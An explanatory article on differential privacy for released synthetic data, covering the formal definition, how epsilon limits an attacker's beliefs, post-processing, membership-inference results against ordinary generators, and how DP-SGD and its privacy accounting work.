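# Differential privacy for released synthetic data and generators trained with DP-SGD

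## What does it mean for released synthetic data to be differentially private?

Synthetic data are artificial records that stand in for real ones. A hospital that wants outside researchers to study its admissions but cannot share patient files may train a generative model (a generator) on the files and publish a table of invented patients drawn from it. The table has the same columns as the original and, if the generator is good, much the same patterns, such as how age relates to diagnosis and which drugs appear together. Inventing the patients does not by itself guarantee privacy, because the rows are computed from real patients' data and generators sometimes reproduce parts of that data. Differential privacy (DP) is the usual mathematical standard for such releases. It is a property of the algorithm that produced the table, and roughly means that the algorithm behaves almost the same way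 whether or not any one patient's data were in its input.

In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health released a differentially private dataset of 165,915 synthetic records of single births in 2014, with six columns, including the mother's age, the week of pregnancy and the baby's weight. *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (Hod and Canetti, 2024) describes how Hod and Canetti designed the release with the ministry. They first proposed the more common approach, a fixed list of statistics with noise added, but the officials strongly rejected it because they wanted one row per birth. The ministry did not train its generator with DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for training neural networks privately, but its guarantee has the same form as one from DP-SGD, with two numbers, epsilon (ε) = 9.98 and delta (δ) = 0.

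### The definition

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one privacy unit, which is what the guarantee protects. Here the unit is one patient's record. Neighbouring datasets can differ either because one record was added or removed, or because one was replaced by another. The choice of definition matters when comparing guarantees. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide written mostly by Google researchers, treats the replacement version as about twice as strong at the same epsilon, since a replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition.

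The standard definition, as Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give it, is this. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The data are fixed, so the probability comes only from M's random choices. D and D′ can swap places, so the inequality holds in both directions. S can be any set of outputs, such as all tables that contain a 93-year-old woman with a certain rare disease.

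A differentially private algorithm must be randomized unless its output is the same for every dataset. If a deterministic algorithm gives different outputs on two datasets, and one dataset is changed into the other a row at a time, the output must change at some step. An attacker who knows that the real data are one of the two datasets on either side of that step can tell from the output which one it is, and so learns the row that differs.

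Epsilon bounds the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta is a small amount added to that bound. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure". Delta has to be very small, and *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) shows why with an example. Suppose an algorithm picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. Replacing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most 1/n, so the algorithm satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes someone every time it runs.

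Publishers therefore set delta below 1/n, but there is less agreement on how far below. Ponomareva and colleagues mention 1/n^1.1 as a typical value. For a dataset the size of the Israeli one, that is about 1.8 in a million, against a 1/n of 6 in a million. Kasiviswanathan and Smith's theorem about attackers with arbitrary beliefs has a failure probability of 4√(nδ), which is above 1 at that setting, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. Reducing the failure probability to 1% would require a delta of about 4 in 100 billion. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so this does not prove the common setting unsafe, but it suggests that a smaller delta is worth using where the drawbacks are small.

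### Epsilon as a limit on belief

Epsilon has no natural unit, and the easiest way to read it is through what an attacker can come to believe. Suppose the attacker knows every record in the hospital's data except that of one patient, Alice. The attacker also knows everything about Alice except whether she is in the data, and gives that a prior probability p. The attacker then sees the output. By Bayes' rule, the odds that Alice is in the data get multiplied by the ratio of two probabilities: that of this output with Alice included, and that of the same output without her. Under pure DP the ratio is at most e^ε. Desfontaines, in the doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, compares this to a bookmaker's odds, which cannot move much after the release. Turning odds back into probabilities gives

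posterior ≤ p / (p + (1 − p)·e^(−ε)).

The table shows the ceiling for several values.

| Epsilon (δ = 0) | From a prior of 1% | From a prior of 10% | From a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 11% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 3 | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

Pure DP also limits how far the attacker's belief can fall. At ε = 1, a belief of 50% can fall no lower than 27%. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, proved that these limits on belief are equivalent to pure DP, since any algorithm that keeps such an attacker's belief within them for every dataset, target and prior satisfies pure DP with that epsilon.

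DP limits the absolute change in risk as well as the relative change. Kazan and colleagues give a bound on the absolute change in response to critics who object that people should care about it instead of the relative change. For any prior, the absolute change is at most (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1). This is 24 percentage points at ε = 1 and 96 points at ε = 8, where in the worst case an attacker's confidence rises from 1.8% to 98.2%.

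Epsilon values considered acceptable in practice can allow an attacker to learn a great deal. Ponomareva and colleagues call values below ten reasonable and values below one strong, yet at the Israeli release's 9.98, the formula allows an attacker's confidence to rise from 1% to 99.5%. Hod and Canetti grant that this value is high in theory, but defend it because it lies in the middle of the range of past releases and published evidence suggests it protects against practical attackers. Both points are fair, but neither follows from the definition. The figures are upper bounds over all algorithms with a given epsilon, and a particular algorithm may leak less. They also assume an attacker who knows all records but one. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attaxonomy*, a classification of privacy attacks, that such an attacker is in many settings far too strong to guide the choice of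 epsilon. The formal guarantee gives meaningful protection even against that attacker at ε = 1, but very little at 8 or 10, where the case for the release has to rest on what weaker attackers manage to do.

When delta is positive, the limits on an attacker's belief can fail with a probability somewhat larger than delta. Kazan and colleagues point this out to correct the common description of (ε, δ)-DP as "pure DP with probability 1 − δ", which Dwork and Roth also come close to using. In the corrected version, the reader picks a tolerable failure rate, and the limits then hold with a slightly larger epsilon. With a failure rate of 1% and a delta of one in a million, the increase is negligible. In their example, a hypothetical company uses DP-SGD with ε = 1.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With 95% probability, an attacker whose belief starts at 50% ends no higher than 86%, and one whose belief starts at 10%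 ends no higher than 40%.

### One payment, then any number of samples

The hospital's release has two stages. First, a training algorithm M reads the patient records D and outputs the generator's parameters, V = M(D). Then, without reading D again, the generator turns a random seed Z into synthetic records f_V(Z). Z can stand for any number of seeds, and f_V(Z) for the whole table of records they produce.

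If training satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, so does the table. This is the post-processing rule, and its proof is short. Fix a seed z and a set S of possible tables. Let T be the set of parameter values v for which f_v(z) is in S. Then, writing V′ for M(D′),

Pr[f_V(z) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f_V′(z) ∈ S] + δ.

The middle step applies the definition of DP to T. If the seeds are random, we average both sides over z. The inequality still holds because fresh random seeds have the same distribution whichever dataset the hospital trained on.

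The argument needs two conditions:

1. Sampling must not read D again. If the hospital discards invented patients who look too much like real ones, the set T depends on the data and the middle step fails.
2. Z must be independent of D. If the hospital starts the generator from encoded versions of real patients, the two sides of the inequality average over different seeds.

The second condition allows someone to study the trained model and choose seeds based on what they learn. This adds no privacy loss, because they are still computing only on V.

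The proof does not depend on the number of records drawn. The hospital's (ε, δ) guarantee for training covers all the samples anyone ever draws, taken together. We can call this a "one-shot guarantee", though the term is not established and the literature usually just cites post-processing. An attacker with endless samples can at best work out the generator's whole output distribution, which is a function of V, and V was already safe to publish at the stated epsilon.

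The same reasoning applies to later uses of the table. Researchers can query it, have people label it, or train a diagnostic model on it without increasing epsilon. The Israeli team used this rule when officials insisted that no row of the published table be unique. The team altered the synthetic table until it had no unique rows, and because it did this without going back to the births registry, epsilon did not increase. Its checks of the table's accuracy did use the registry, so they had to be differentially private as well. Further training on the original data also increases epsilon, as Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) note in their account of commercial products in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*.

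By contrast, a system that keeps patient records behind a server and answers researchers' questions with added noise runs a new computation on the data for each answer, and the privacy losses add up. Under basic composition, k algorithms run on the same data, with guarantees (ε₁, δ₁) to (ε_k, δ_k), jointly satisfy DP with the sum of the epsilons and the sum of the deltas. Kazan and colleagues translate this into a ceiling on an attacker's belief. If every answer has ε = 0.05, which is very strict, and the attacker starts at 50%, the ceiling passes 80% after 28 answers under basic composition. Under the tightest known composition theorem, it passes 80% after 96 answers. In another of their examples, an organisation publishes statistics about the same users every day, and the ceiling reaches 83% after a week and passes 99% after 58 days.

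Adding noise directly to the output of a non-private generator would have the same problem. In *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025) observe that the privacy loss would grow with the number of published records. They know of no successful use of this method.

Composition still applies to the hospital's case. Training reads the data many times, and the privacy loss from every DP-SGD step counts toward the total, which stops growing when training ends.

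The one-shot guarantee does not ensure accuracy. Dwork and Roth warn that a one-time release has to serve questions nobody has asked yet, and that answering all possible questions accurately is impossible. Hod and Canetti cite a 2011 result by Ullman and Vadhan that, in general, no efficient method can produce private row-level data that stay accurate even for all two-way tables, meaning counts over every pair of columns. Drawing more rows does not help, because extra rows describe the generator more precisely but add no information about the patients.

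### What the attacker may hold

A publisher has some control over how much of this process outsiders can see. Four positions matter, from weakest to strongest:

1. Samples only. The attacker has the published table. The hospital keeps the model and the seeds to itself, or deletes them.
2. Chosen seeds. The attacker can query the generator, typically through an online interface, and decides what goes into it.
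3. The weights. The attacker has V and can run or dissect the generator at will.
4. Every training step. The attacker also sees each intermediate state of the model during training.

Cummings and colleagues order attackers in much the same way, and add a stronger one who can tamper with the training steps. The term "black-box" can mislead readers because Cummings and colleagues use it for an attacker who has the final weights, while Ganev and De Cristofaro use it for one who can only query the model and call access to the weights "white-box".

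By post-processing, the same privacy bound applies to attackers in the first three positions, because whatever they hold is a function of V. The usual analysis of DP-SGD also covers the fourth, since it treats every intermediate model as public. A reported epsilon therefore applies to an attacker who sees far more than a table of synthetic patients. Ponomareva and colleagues note that releasing only a table gives attackers strictly less to attack than releasing the model behind it, because known methods for extracting training text from language models need access to the model. It is harder to determine whether releasing only the table also improves the formal guarantee. Pierquin and colleagues studied this question for linear regression and found that it does when the random seeds are hidden and the publisher releases few records. If the attacker chooses the seed, a single record can leak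 as much as the whole model in the worst case.

A privacy analysis should not assume by default that an attacker sees only one synthetic table. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that until about 2022, most synthetic data products generated one table and then discarded the model. Newer products let customers query the model directly and generate as many tables as they like.

### Facts about the population

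DP does not stop anyone from learning things about a person that follow from facts about people in general. In the standard example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who reads it raises the premiums of a smoker, Mr. X. The insurer would have drawn the same conclusion about him if he had never been in the study. As Kasiviswanathan and Smith state the guarantee, an attacker draws nearly the same conclusions about a person whether or not the release used that person's data. No useful release can guarantee that the attacker learns nothing about the person, since anything a release reveals about smokers in general also applies to the smokers the attacker knows. The belief limits avoid this difficulty only because they assume an attacker who already knows everyone else's records and so has nothing left to learn about the population.

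Researchers have argued publicly over this distinction. In 2021, Kenny and colleagues tested the US Census Bureau's new differentially private system. They found that its output predicted voters' ethnicity from surname and address about as well as the older data had, and concluded that the system might not protect everyone's privacy. Ten specialists replied in a joint statement, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), that the prediction relies on how names and places are correlated across the population. They said that it changes when the person moves house and reveals nothing about any individual's census form. They are right under the definition of differential privacy. Synthetic data almost has to allow this kind of inference, because a table from which nobody could learn anything about patients in general would be useless.

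Dwork and Roth acknowledge that the study may still harm the smoker, by raising his premiums, or help him, by persuading him to quit. They claim only that staying out of the data would not have spared him the harm. Similarly, if the hospital's table shows that a certain drug is associated with liver disease, an employer can draw conclusions about anyone known to take the drug, including people the hospital has never treated. Any epsilon that prevented this would also hide the pattern from researchers.

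## Are synthetic samples private if the generator was trained in the ordinary way?

A generator trained without differential privacy can reveal information about individual training records. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to attack diffusion models, which produce a record by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The organisers trained each model on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. Teams then received a list of transactions, half of them from the training data, and had to identify that half, a task called membership inference. They could practise on similar models whose training data the organisers had disclosed. A team's score was the share of training transactions it identified while wrongly flagging at most 10% of the others, so random guessing scores 10%. The winners scored 46% when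 they had the model and 25% when they had only its synthetic table. In the second case, a transaction they flagged had a 71% chance of having been in the training data, against 50% before the attack. When the data consisted of several linked tables, the winners scored 23% from synthetic data alone, and the runner-up attack, *MIA-EPT* (2025), scored 20%.

A score of 25% proves that the synthetic table leaks, but it is an average over many transactions. Even a generator with ε = 1 could allow a score of 27%, because under DP the share of correct guesses is at most e^ε times the share of false alarms, plus δ. But an ordinary generator has no such limit for any record, and it reproduces some training records almost exactly. Carlini and colleagues showed this for images in 2023. As *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) recounts, they trained 16 diffusion models,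 each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Among about 1.05 million generated images they found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.6% of the set. They needed the training set to find the copies, so an outsider without it could not have run the same search. Copying can be much more common in medical imaging. *RELICT-NI*, a study of synthetic brain scans, classified 90% of the generated CT scans as replicas of training scans, but only 10% of the generated MR angiograms.

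The amount of leakage also seems to depend on the type of model. Most MIDST teams attacked TabDDPM, which adds and removes noise in the data columns directly. The few that also attacked TabSyn, which works on a compressed version of the data, did worse against it. *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) found the same difference, especially with small training sets, and so did *FERMI* (2026). But Shafieinejad and colleagues warn that attackers have studied compressed-data models less, so TabSyn may only look safer. They also note that developers usually check privacy by measuring how close synthetic records are to the nearest real ones, and that stronger tests find leakage in data assessed this way.

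### The randomness of sampling

Drawing samples from a generator is random, and that randomness may hide each person well enough without any noise in training. The idea is attractive because private training lowers the quality of the output. Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, proved a theorem of this kind for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which the generator learns to make records that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones.

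Suppose a hospital makes k random draws from its m patient records, trains a GAN on them in the ordinary way, and publishes n synthetic records. The theorem gives (ε, δ)-DP for this whole procedure, for any ε > 0 and any

δ > nΓ / (ε(1 − e^(−ε))) · (2Δ/m + τ) + 2ξ.

Here Δ is the largest score a discriminator can give, Γ measures the complexity of the combination of discriminators needed to express the difference between two generators, τ is the error in fitting the GAN to the data, and ξ is a small failure probability.

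The proof starts from the fact that replacing one patient changes a discriminator's average score on the data by at most 2Δ/m. If the GAN fits its data closely, the generators trained on two neighbouring datasets differ by at most 2Δ/m + τ, which is only slightly more. Multiplying this by Γ gives a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. Drawing n records multiplies the divergence by n. When the divergence is small, outputs that are more than e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under the other are rare, and δ bounds their probability.

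Some of the assumptions restrict the discriminators, whose scores must be bounded and change smoothly with the network's parameters. The negative of every allowed discriminator must also be allowed, and weighted sums of discriminators must be able to express the logarithm of the ratio between any two generators' densities. Lin and colleagues note that this last condition holds when the generator is invertible and the discriminator has two more layers than the generator, but that some of the assumptions fail for other GANs.

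The assumption about fit is harder to meet. For δ to be of order n/m, τ has to be much smaller than 1/m. One part of τ shrinks only as 1/√k, so k has to be well above m². With 100,000 patients, that is more than ten billion draws, or 100,000 passes over the data. The rest of τ depends on how well the best possible generator matches the data and how close training comes to that generator. Lin and colleagues assume this part is negligible and say that measuring it remains a challenge.

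Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee is weak, because publishing n of the m real records at random satisfies (0, n/m)-DP, which is the same rate. Kasiviswanathan and Smith give the example with n = 1.

With m = 100,000 and constants ignored, δ is about 1 in 100,000 for one synthetic record, which is already too large for a dataset of this size. For 10,000 records δ is 0.1, and for 100,000 records it reaches 1, at which point any mechanism satisfies the definition. Raising ε hardly helps, because δ falls only in proportion to 1/ε. Reducing δ from 0.1 to one in a million would require an ε of about 100,000. A better proof could not improve the rate in general, because Lin and colleagues also show that for a single record and an ε of order 1/m, δ cannot shrink faster than 1/m. They conclude that publishers who want a meaningful guarantee need DP-SGD or another private training method.

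Their second result concerns membership inference. The attacker can draw unlimited samples from the generator and must judge whether a given record comes from the training data or the wider population. A common measure of such attacks is the AUC, the probability that the attacker scores a random training record above a random outsider. Guessing gives 0.5. Lin and colleagues prove that the AUC is at most 1/2 + r − r²/2, where r is the total variation distance between the generator's distribution and the population's, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. For GANs trained on m records, their bound on r shrinks as m^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many records. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.056 for 100,000 records, which limits the AUC to 0.555.

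This bound does not weaken as the hospital publishes more records, but it is no substitute for DP because it averages over people. If a generator fully exposed 1,000 of 100,000 patients and perfectly protected the rest, the AUC would be only 0.505. The bound also assumes that the probability of training ending with particular parameters falls exponentially with their total loss on the data. Lin and colleagues say this is unlikely to hold strictly.

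The unknown constants matter too. The distance r also limits the gap between an attacker's true-positive and false-positive rates. For 20,000 records, ignoring constants, that limit would be 8 percentage points. The MIDST winners achieved a gap of 15 points using only synthetic tables. They attacked diffusion models, so their result does not refute a theorem about GANs, but it is a reason not to treat the theorem's rate as an estimate of actual risk.

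### Testing each record before release

A publisher could also test each synthetic record and withhold the risky ones. *Plausible Deniability for Privacy-Preserving Data Synthesis* (Bindschaedler, Shokri and Gunter, 2017) proposes such a test. Its method picks a real record at random as the source (the paper calls it a "seed") and replaces some of its attributes with values drawn from a statistical model. The synthetic record has plausible deniability if at least k real records, including the source, could have produced it with probabilities within a factor γ of each other. The method discards synthetic records that fail.

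Post-processing does not cover this method, because it reads the patient data for every synthetic record. A fixed threshold would itself leak information. If exactly k patients could have produced a synthetic record, removing any one of them would block its release, so an attacker who knows the other k − 1 learns from its publication that the last one is in the data. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore add fresh random noise to the threshold in every test, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε₀. They prove that one run of the method, which publishes at most one record, satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with

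ε = ε₀ + ln(1 + γ/t) and δ = e^(−ε₀(k − t)),

where t can be any whole number from 1 to k − 1. The ε₀ is the cost of the noisy test. The logarithm covers the chance that an added patient becomes the source: if t others could already have produced the same record with similar probability, one more raises its probability by a factor of at most 1 + γ/t. If there are fewer than t others, the record is very unlikely to pass, and δ covers that case.

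With ε₀ = 0.5, γ = 2, k = 48 and t = 20, for instance, ε is 0.60 and δ is about 8 in ten million, which is a strong guarantee for one record. But over 10,000 runs, basic composition gives an ε of about 6,000 and a δ of 0.008. Tighter composition theorems lower this ε, though not to a useful level. The hospital could choose a larger k and settings with less privacy loss per record, but then more records would fail the test. This matters in practice because Bindschaedler and colleagues advertise generating over a million records from US census survey data in less than an hour.

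Their test also protects only the source records. The statistical model is learned from real data too, so it still needs private training, which they do with separate DP algorithms on other parts of the dataset.

### A generator whose sampling noise is enough

Donald Rubin, who proposed synthetic data in 1993, seems to have considered it safe because none of its records belongs to a real person. In *On the Formal Privacy Guarantees of Synthetic Data* (2024), Neunhoeffer, Latner and Drechsler examined what formal guarantee generators in Rubin's tradition can have, and found one for a very simple case. The data are a single column of n numbers, each clamped between −d and d, and the population variance σ² is public. The generator computes the column's mean and draws synthetic values from a Gaussian with that mean and variance σ².

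Each synthetic value is then the true mean plus Gaussian noise. The Gaussian mechanism, a basic DP method for publishing a statistic, produces the same output. Replacing one person's number moves the mean by at most 2d/n, and the privacy loss depends on the size of that shift relative to σ. Neunhoeffer and colleagues measure the loss with rho (ρ), the parameter of a DP variant called zero-concentrated DP, in which the losses from several releases add up. One synthetic value has a loss of ρ = 2d²/(n²σ²), and each further value adds the same amount.

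In their example, n = 1,000, d = 4 and σ = 1. The table converts the total privacy loss, ρ, to epsilon with the standard formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

| Synthetic values published | Rho | Epsilon at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000032 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.2 |
| 15,625 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 70 |

A synthetic column as long as the original thus has a good guarantee, although nobody added noise on purpose. For larger releases, the hospital would do better to add noise to the mean once and sample from a Gaussian around the noisy mean. With ρ = 0.5, the same as for releasing 15,625 values without added noise, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.008. The average of those 15,625 values has the same typical error, so researchers would learn the mean equally well. The hospital could then publish a million values, and ε would still be 5.3.

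The guarantee from ordinary training is also easily lost. If all patients had the same value, σ would be zero and a single synthetic value would reveal that value. If the hospital has to estimate the variance from its own data, ρ depends on those data, so publishing ρ leaks information about them. The estimated variance then needs protection too. Neunhoeffer and colleagues expect a similar result for several columns if all the variances and correlations are public, but a much harder problem if they are not.

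### Counting the noise in diffusion sampling

Diffusion models add Gaussian noise during sampling, so a similar calculation might work for images. At each step, the sampler moves a noisy image towards an estimate of the clean one, normally produced by a neural network called the denoiser, and adds a little fresh noise. Counting the fresh noise as privacy protection requires knowing how much a single training image can change the estimate, and nobody has a workable way to calculate that for a trained network.

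Cheng, Kim and Park (2026), in *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, avoid this problem by replacing the network with a formula called an empirical denoiser. It averages the private images, giving more weight to those more likely to have produced the current noisy image. They cap the length of each image's contribution at C. The exact formula also divides by a quantity computed from the private data, but they replace that quantity with a public constant β.

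With these changes, each step is a Gaussian mechanism. Cheng and colleagues state its cost in Gaussian DP, whose single parameter, mu (μ), means that telling neighbouring datasets apart is as hard as telling apart two unit-variance Gaussians with means μ apart. With N private images, noise level t and step size Δt, the cost of one step is

μ_t = (2C / (βN)) · √(2Δt / t³).

The total for all steps is μ = √(Σ μ_t²). The last steps, when the noise is low and the details appear, account for most of the total because t³ is in the denominator.

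If all private images contribute to every step, a single recognisable output requires an ε of about 200. At an ε of about 1, the sampler has to stop so early that the output looks like pure noise. By the same composition formula, a hundred recognisable images would require an ε of more than 10,000.

Cheng and colleagues reduce the privacy loss in two ways. First, they use only a small random subset of the private images for each output. With a subset of 50 from CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, each private image has a 0.1% chance of contributing to a given output, and over 50,000 outputs it contributes to about 50. The sampler keeps the same subset for the whole output, because a new subset at every step would pull the image towards different content and prevent it from settling. The privacy amplification from subsampling therefore applies once per output, not once per step. A private image in the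 subset influences every step, so its μ_t values must be combined before the amplification is applied.

Second, the method stops using private images about 65% of the way through the steps, adds some noise back, and uses a neural denoiser trained on public images to finish the picture. This last stage is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss.

For 50,000 outputs, ε is at most 11.38 on CIFAR-10 (δ = 10⁻⁵) and at most 6.77 on CelebA-64, a set of face photographs (δ = 10⁻⁶). The FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better), is 27.1 on CIFAR-10 and 25.7 on CelebA-64. Much of this quality probably comes from the public denoiser. On CIFAR-10, a version that stopped using private images earlier had an ε of only 0.30 and still reached an FID of 30.4.

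Those epsilons cover only 50,000 images. Each additional image uses the private data again and raises the total epsilon, as each token does in language-model methods that count privacy loss per token. A publisher who uses this sampler has to fix the number of images in advance or recalculate epsilon as the collection grows.

The owner of an ordinary diffusion model cannot quote these figures either, because no network in this sampler learns from the private images. Cheng and colleagues compared the sampler's formula with a trained denoiser. The two push the image in nearly the same direction early on, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 at 55% of the way, but the similarity falls to 0.39 by the end. They also considered networks whose output changes only gradually with the input image, but this does not limit how the output changes with the training data, and the noise needed to compensate would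 overwhelm the image.

In one test by Cheng and colleagues, an existing membership attack on a trained denoiser was right 50.7% of the time halfway through sampling. The theoretical ceiling for the empirical denoiser, with subsets of 1% of the data, was 50.3%. Both figures are close to guessing, and some excess was expected because the trained denoiser had used all the images. Still, the empirical denoiser's ceiling clearly does not apply to the trained one. Cheng and colleagues describe a guarantee for neural denoisers as an open problem.

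An earlier method by Sehwag and colleagues (2023) trains many neural denoisers on separate parts of the private data, so that each record affects only one, and combines their clipped outputs. Its privacy guarantee covers a single sample, and they left the total privacy loss from many samples as an open question.

If a diffusion model is trained privately, the privacy loss does not grow as it generates more samples. Several such models also produce better images. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, one of them, DP-LDM, has an FID of 8.4 at ε = 10.

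## How does DP-SGD make training private?

Neural networks normally learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeats one small step thousands of times. In each step, the training program takes a batch of records and computes a gradient for each one. A gradient is a vector with one entry per model parameter, pointing in the direction that increases the model's error on that record fastest. The program averages the gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Each step uses the hospital's patient records, so it can leave information about a patient in the model.

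At each training step, DP-SGD limits the length of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a survey of private training methods, Song and colleagues proposed a noisy version of SGD for linear classifiers in 2013. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues adapted it to deep neural networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) and found a way to bound the total privacy loss much more tightly. DP-SGD adds noise during training because one record's effect on a single step is easy to bound. Abadi and colleagues rejected adding noise only to the finished parameters because there is generally no useful bound on how much one record can change them in a neural network, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model.

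### One training step

Suppose the hospital has N patient records and wants batches of about L records. It chooses a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ and a learning rate η, and starts from random parameters θ. Each step then goes as follows:

1. **Sample.** Include each record in the batch independently with probability q = L/N. This is Poisson subsampling, and the batch size varies from step to step.
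2. **Compute gradients.** For each record i in the batch, compute its own gradient gᵢ.
3. **Clip.** Replace gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C), where ‖gᵢ‖ is its length.
4. **Sum** the clipped gradients.
5. **Add noise.** Add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
6. **Divide** by L, the expected batch size.
7. **Update.** Multiply the result by η and subtract it from θ.

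After T steps, the program outputs θ, and a privacy accountant computes ε and δ from q, σ and T.

Clipping is easiest to see in a model with only two parameters. With C = 1, it does this:

| Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (300, 400) | 500 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Clipping leaves gradients of length 1 or less unchanged and shortens longer ones to length 1 without changing their direction. The last row might come from a patient with a very rare combination of diagnoses, whom the model predicts badly. Adding this patient would shift the sum by 500 without clipping, but clipping limits the shift from any patient to at most 1. If σ = 4, the noise along any direction has a standard deviation of 4, so a shift this small is hard to detect.

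The model can still learn patterns that many patients share, because those patients' gradients add up. If 600 clipped gradients each have a component of 0.1 in the same direction, their sum has a component of 60 in that direction, which is far larger than the noise. A model trained with DP-SGD therefore learns patterns common to many records more readily than details found in only a few.

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient before averaging. Ordinary training sometimes clips gradients too, to keep training stable, but usually after averaging. That would not be enough here, because one enormous gradient could determine the direction of the whole average. DP-SGD also divides by the fixed number L instead of the actual batch size, because the actual batch size depends on who is in the data.

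The bound of C applies when neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one record. If one record replaces another, the old and new gradients can point in opposite directions, so the sum can shift by up to 2C.

The value of C does not affect ε, because the noise grows with C, but it does affect how well the model learns. A small C distorts the average gradient, and a large one adds more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. After the noise is added, the program can use the noisy gradients in any way without weakening the privacy guarantee. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* that Adam, a popular alternative to SGD that keeps running averages of past gradients, therefore has the same privacy guarantee when it uses the noisy gradients.

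### From one step to 10,000

Abadi and colleagues illustrate the accounting with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. One epoch is 100 steps, in which the program processes N records on average, so 100 epochs take 10,000 steps.

The calculation starts with a single step in which Alice's record is certain to be in the batch. The step publishes a sum to which her record contributes at most C, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4C. This is the Gaussian mechanism, and its exact formula gives ε = 0.93 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

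But Alice has only a 1% chance of being in the batch, and if she is not, the step reveals nothing about her. This effect, called privacy amplification by subsampling, turns an (ε, δ) guarantee for the batch into one of roughly (q(e^ε − 1), qδ) for the whole dataset. In this example, the new guarantee has an ε of about 0.015 and a δ of 10⁻⁷. The amplification requires that the sampling is truly random and that the attacker doesn't know who was in each batch. Abadi and colleagues assumed random sampling in their analysis, but their implementation shuffled the records and cut them into batches.

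Finally, the analysis has to combine the privacy guarantees of all the steps. Basic composition adds up their ε and δ values, which gives an ε of about 150 and a δ of 0.001, a guarantee too weak to be useful. Strong composition (also called advanced composition) takes into account that the privacy losses of different steps partly cancel out, so for small losses the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues report that strong composition gives ε = 9.34 for the whole run, with a total δ of 10⁻⁵.

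Strong composition still greatly overestimates the privacy loss. It uses only the ε and δ of each step, so its bound must hold for the worst algorithm with those values. The Gaussian mechanism loses much less privacy over many steps than that worst case.

### The moments accountant

Abadi and colleagues' solution, the moments accountant, tracks the privacy loss in more detail. For a given output, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability with Alice's record to its probability without her record. Because the output is random, the privacy loss is also random. Large losses are rare, and δ has to account for them.

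For one step, the worst case reduces to a single dimension. Measured in units of C, the output without Alice is Gaussian noise around 0. With her, it is noise around 0 with probability 1 − q and noise around 1 with probability q. The accountant computes the log moment of the privacy loss c, defined as

α(λ) = ln E[exp(λc)],

for a range of positive numbers λ. Large values of λ give more weight to large losses. It does this with each of the two distributions as the true one, and keeps the larger result.

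Log moments simply add up under composition, even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. After T identical steps, the total is Tα(λ). Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that the loss exceeds ε by exp(Tα(λ) − λε). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = (Tα(λ) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

Every λ gives a valid guarantee, so the accountant reports the smallest ε it finds. The table shows the calculation for the 100-epoch example, where ln(1/δ) is 11.5.

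| λ | Log moment of one step | Total for 10,000 steps | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000097 | 0.97 | 2.50 |
| 19 | 0.00124 | 12.4 | 1.26 |
| 32 | 0.00348 | 34.8 | 1.45 |

The lowest ε is 1.26, at λ = 19, as Abadi and colleagues report. For the same training run, strong composition gives 9.34. After 400 epochs, ε is 2.55 with this method and 24.22 with strong composition. Under the belief limits for pure DP, an attacker whose belief starts at 50% could reach 78% at ε = 1.26 and 99.99% at ε = 9.34.

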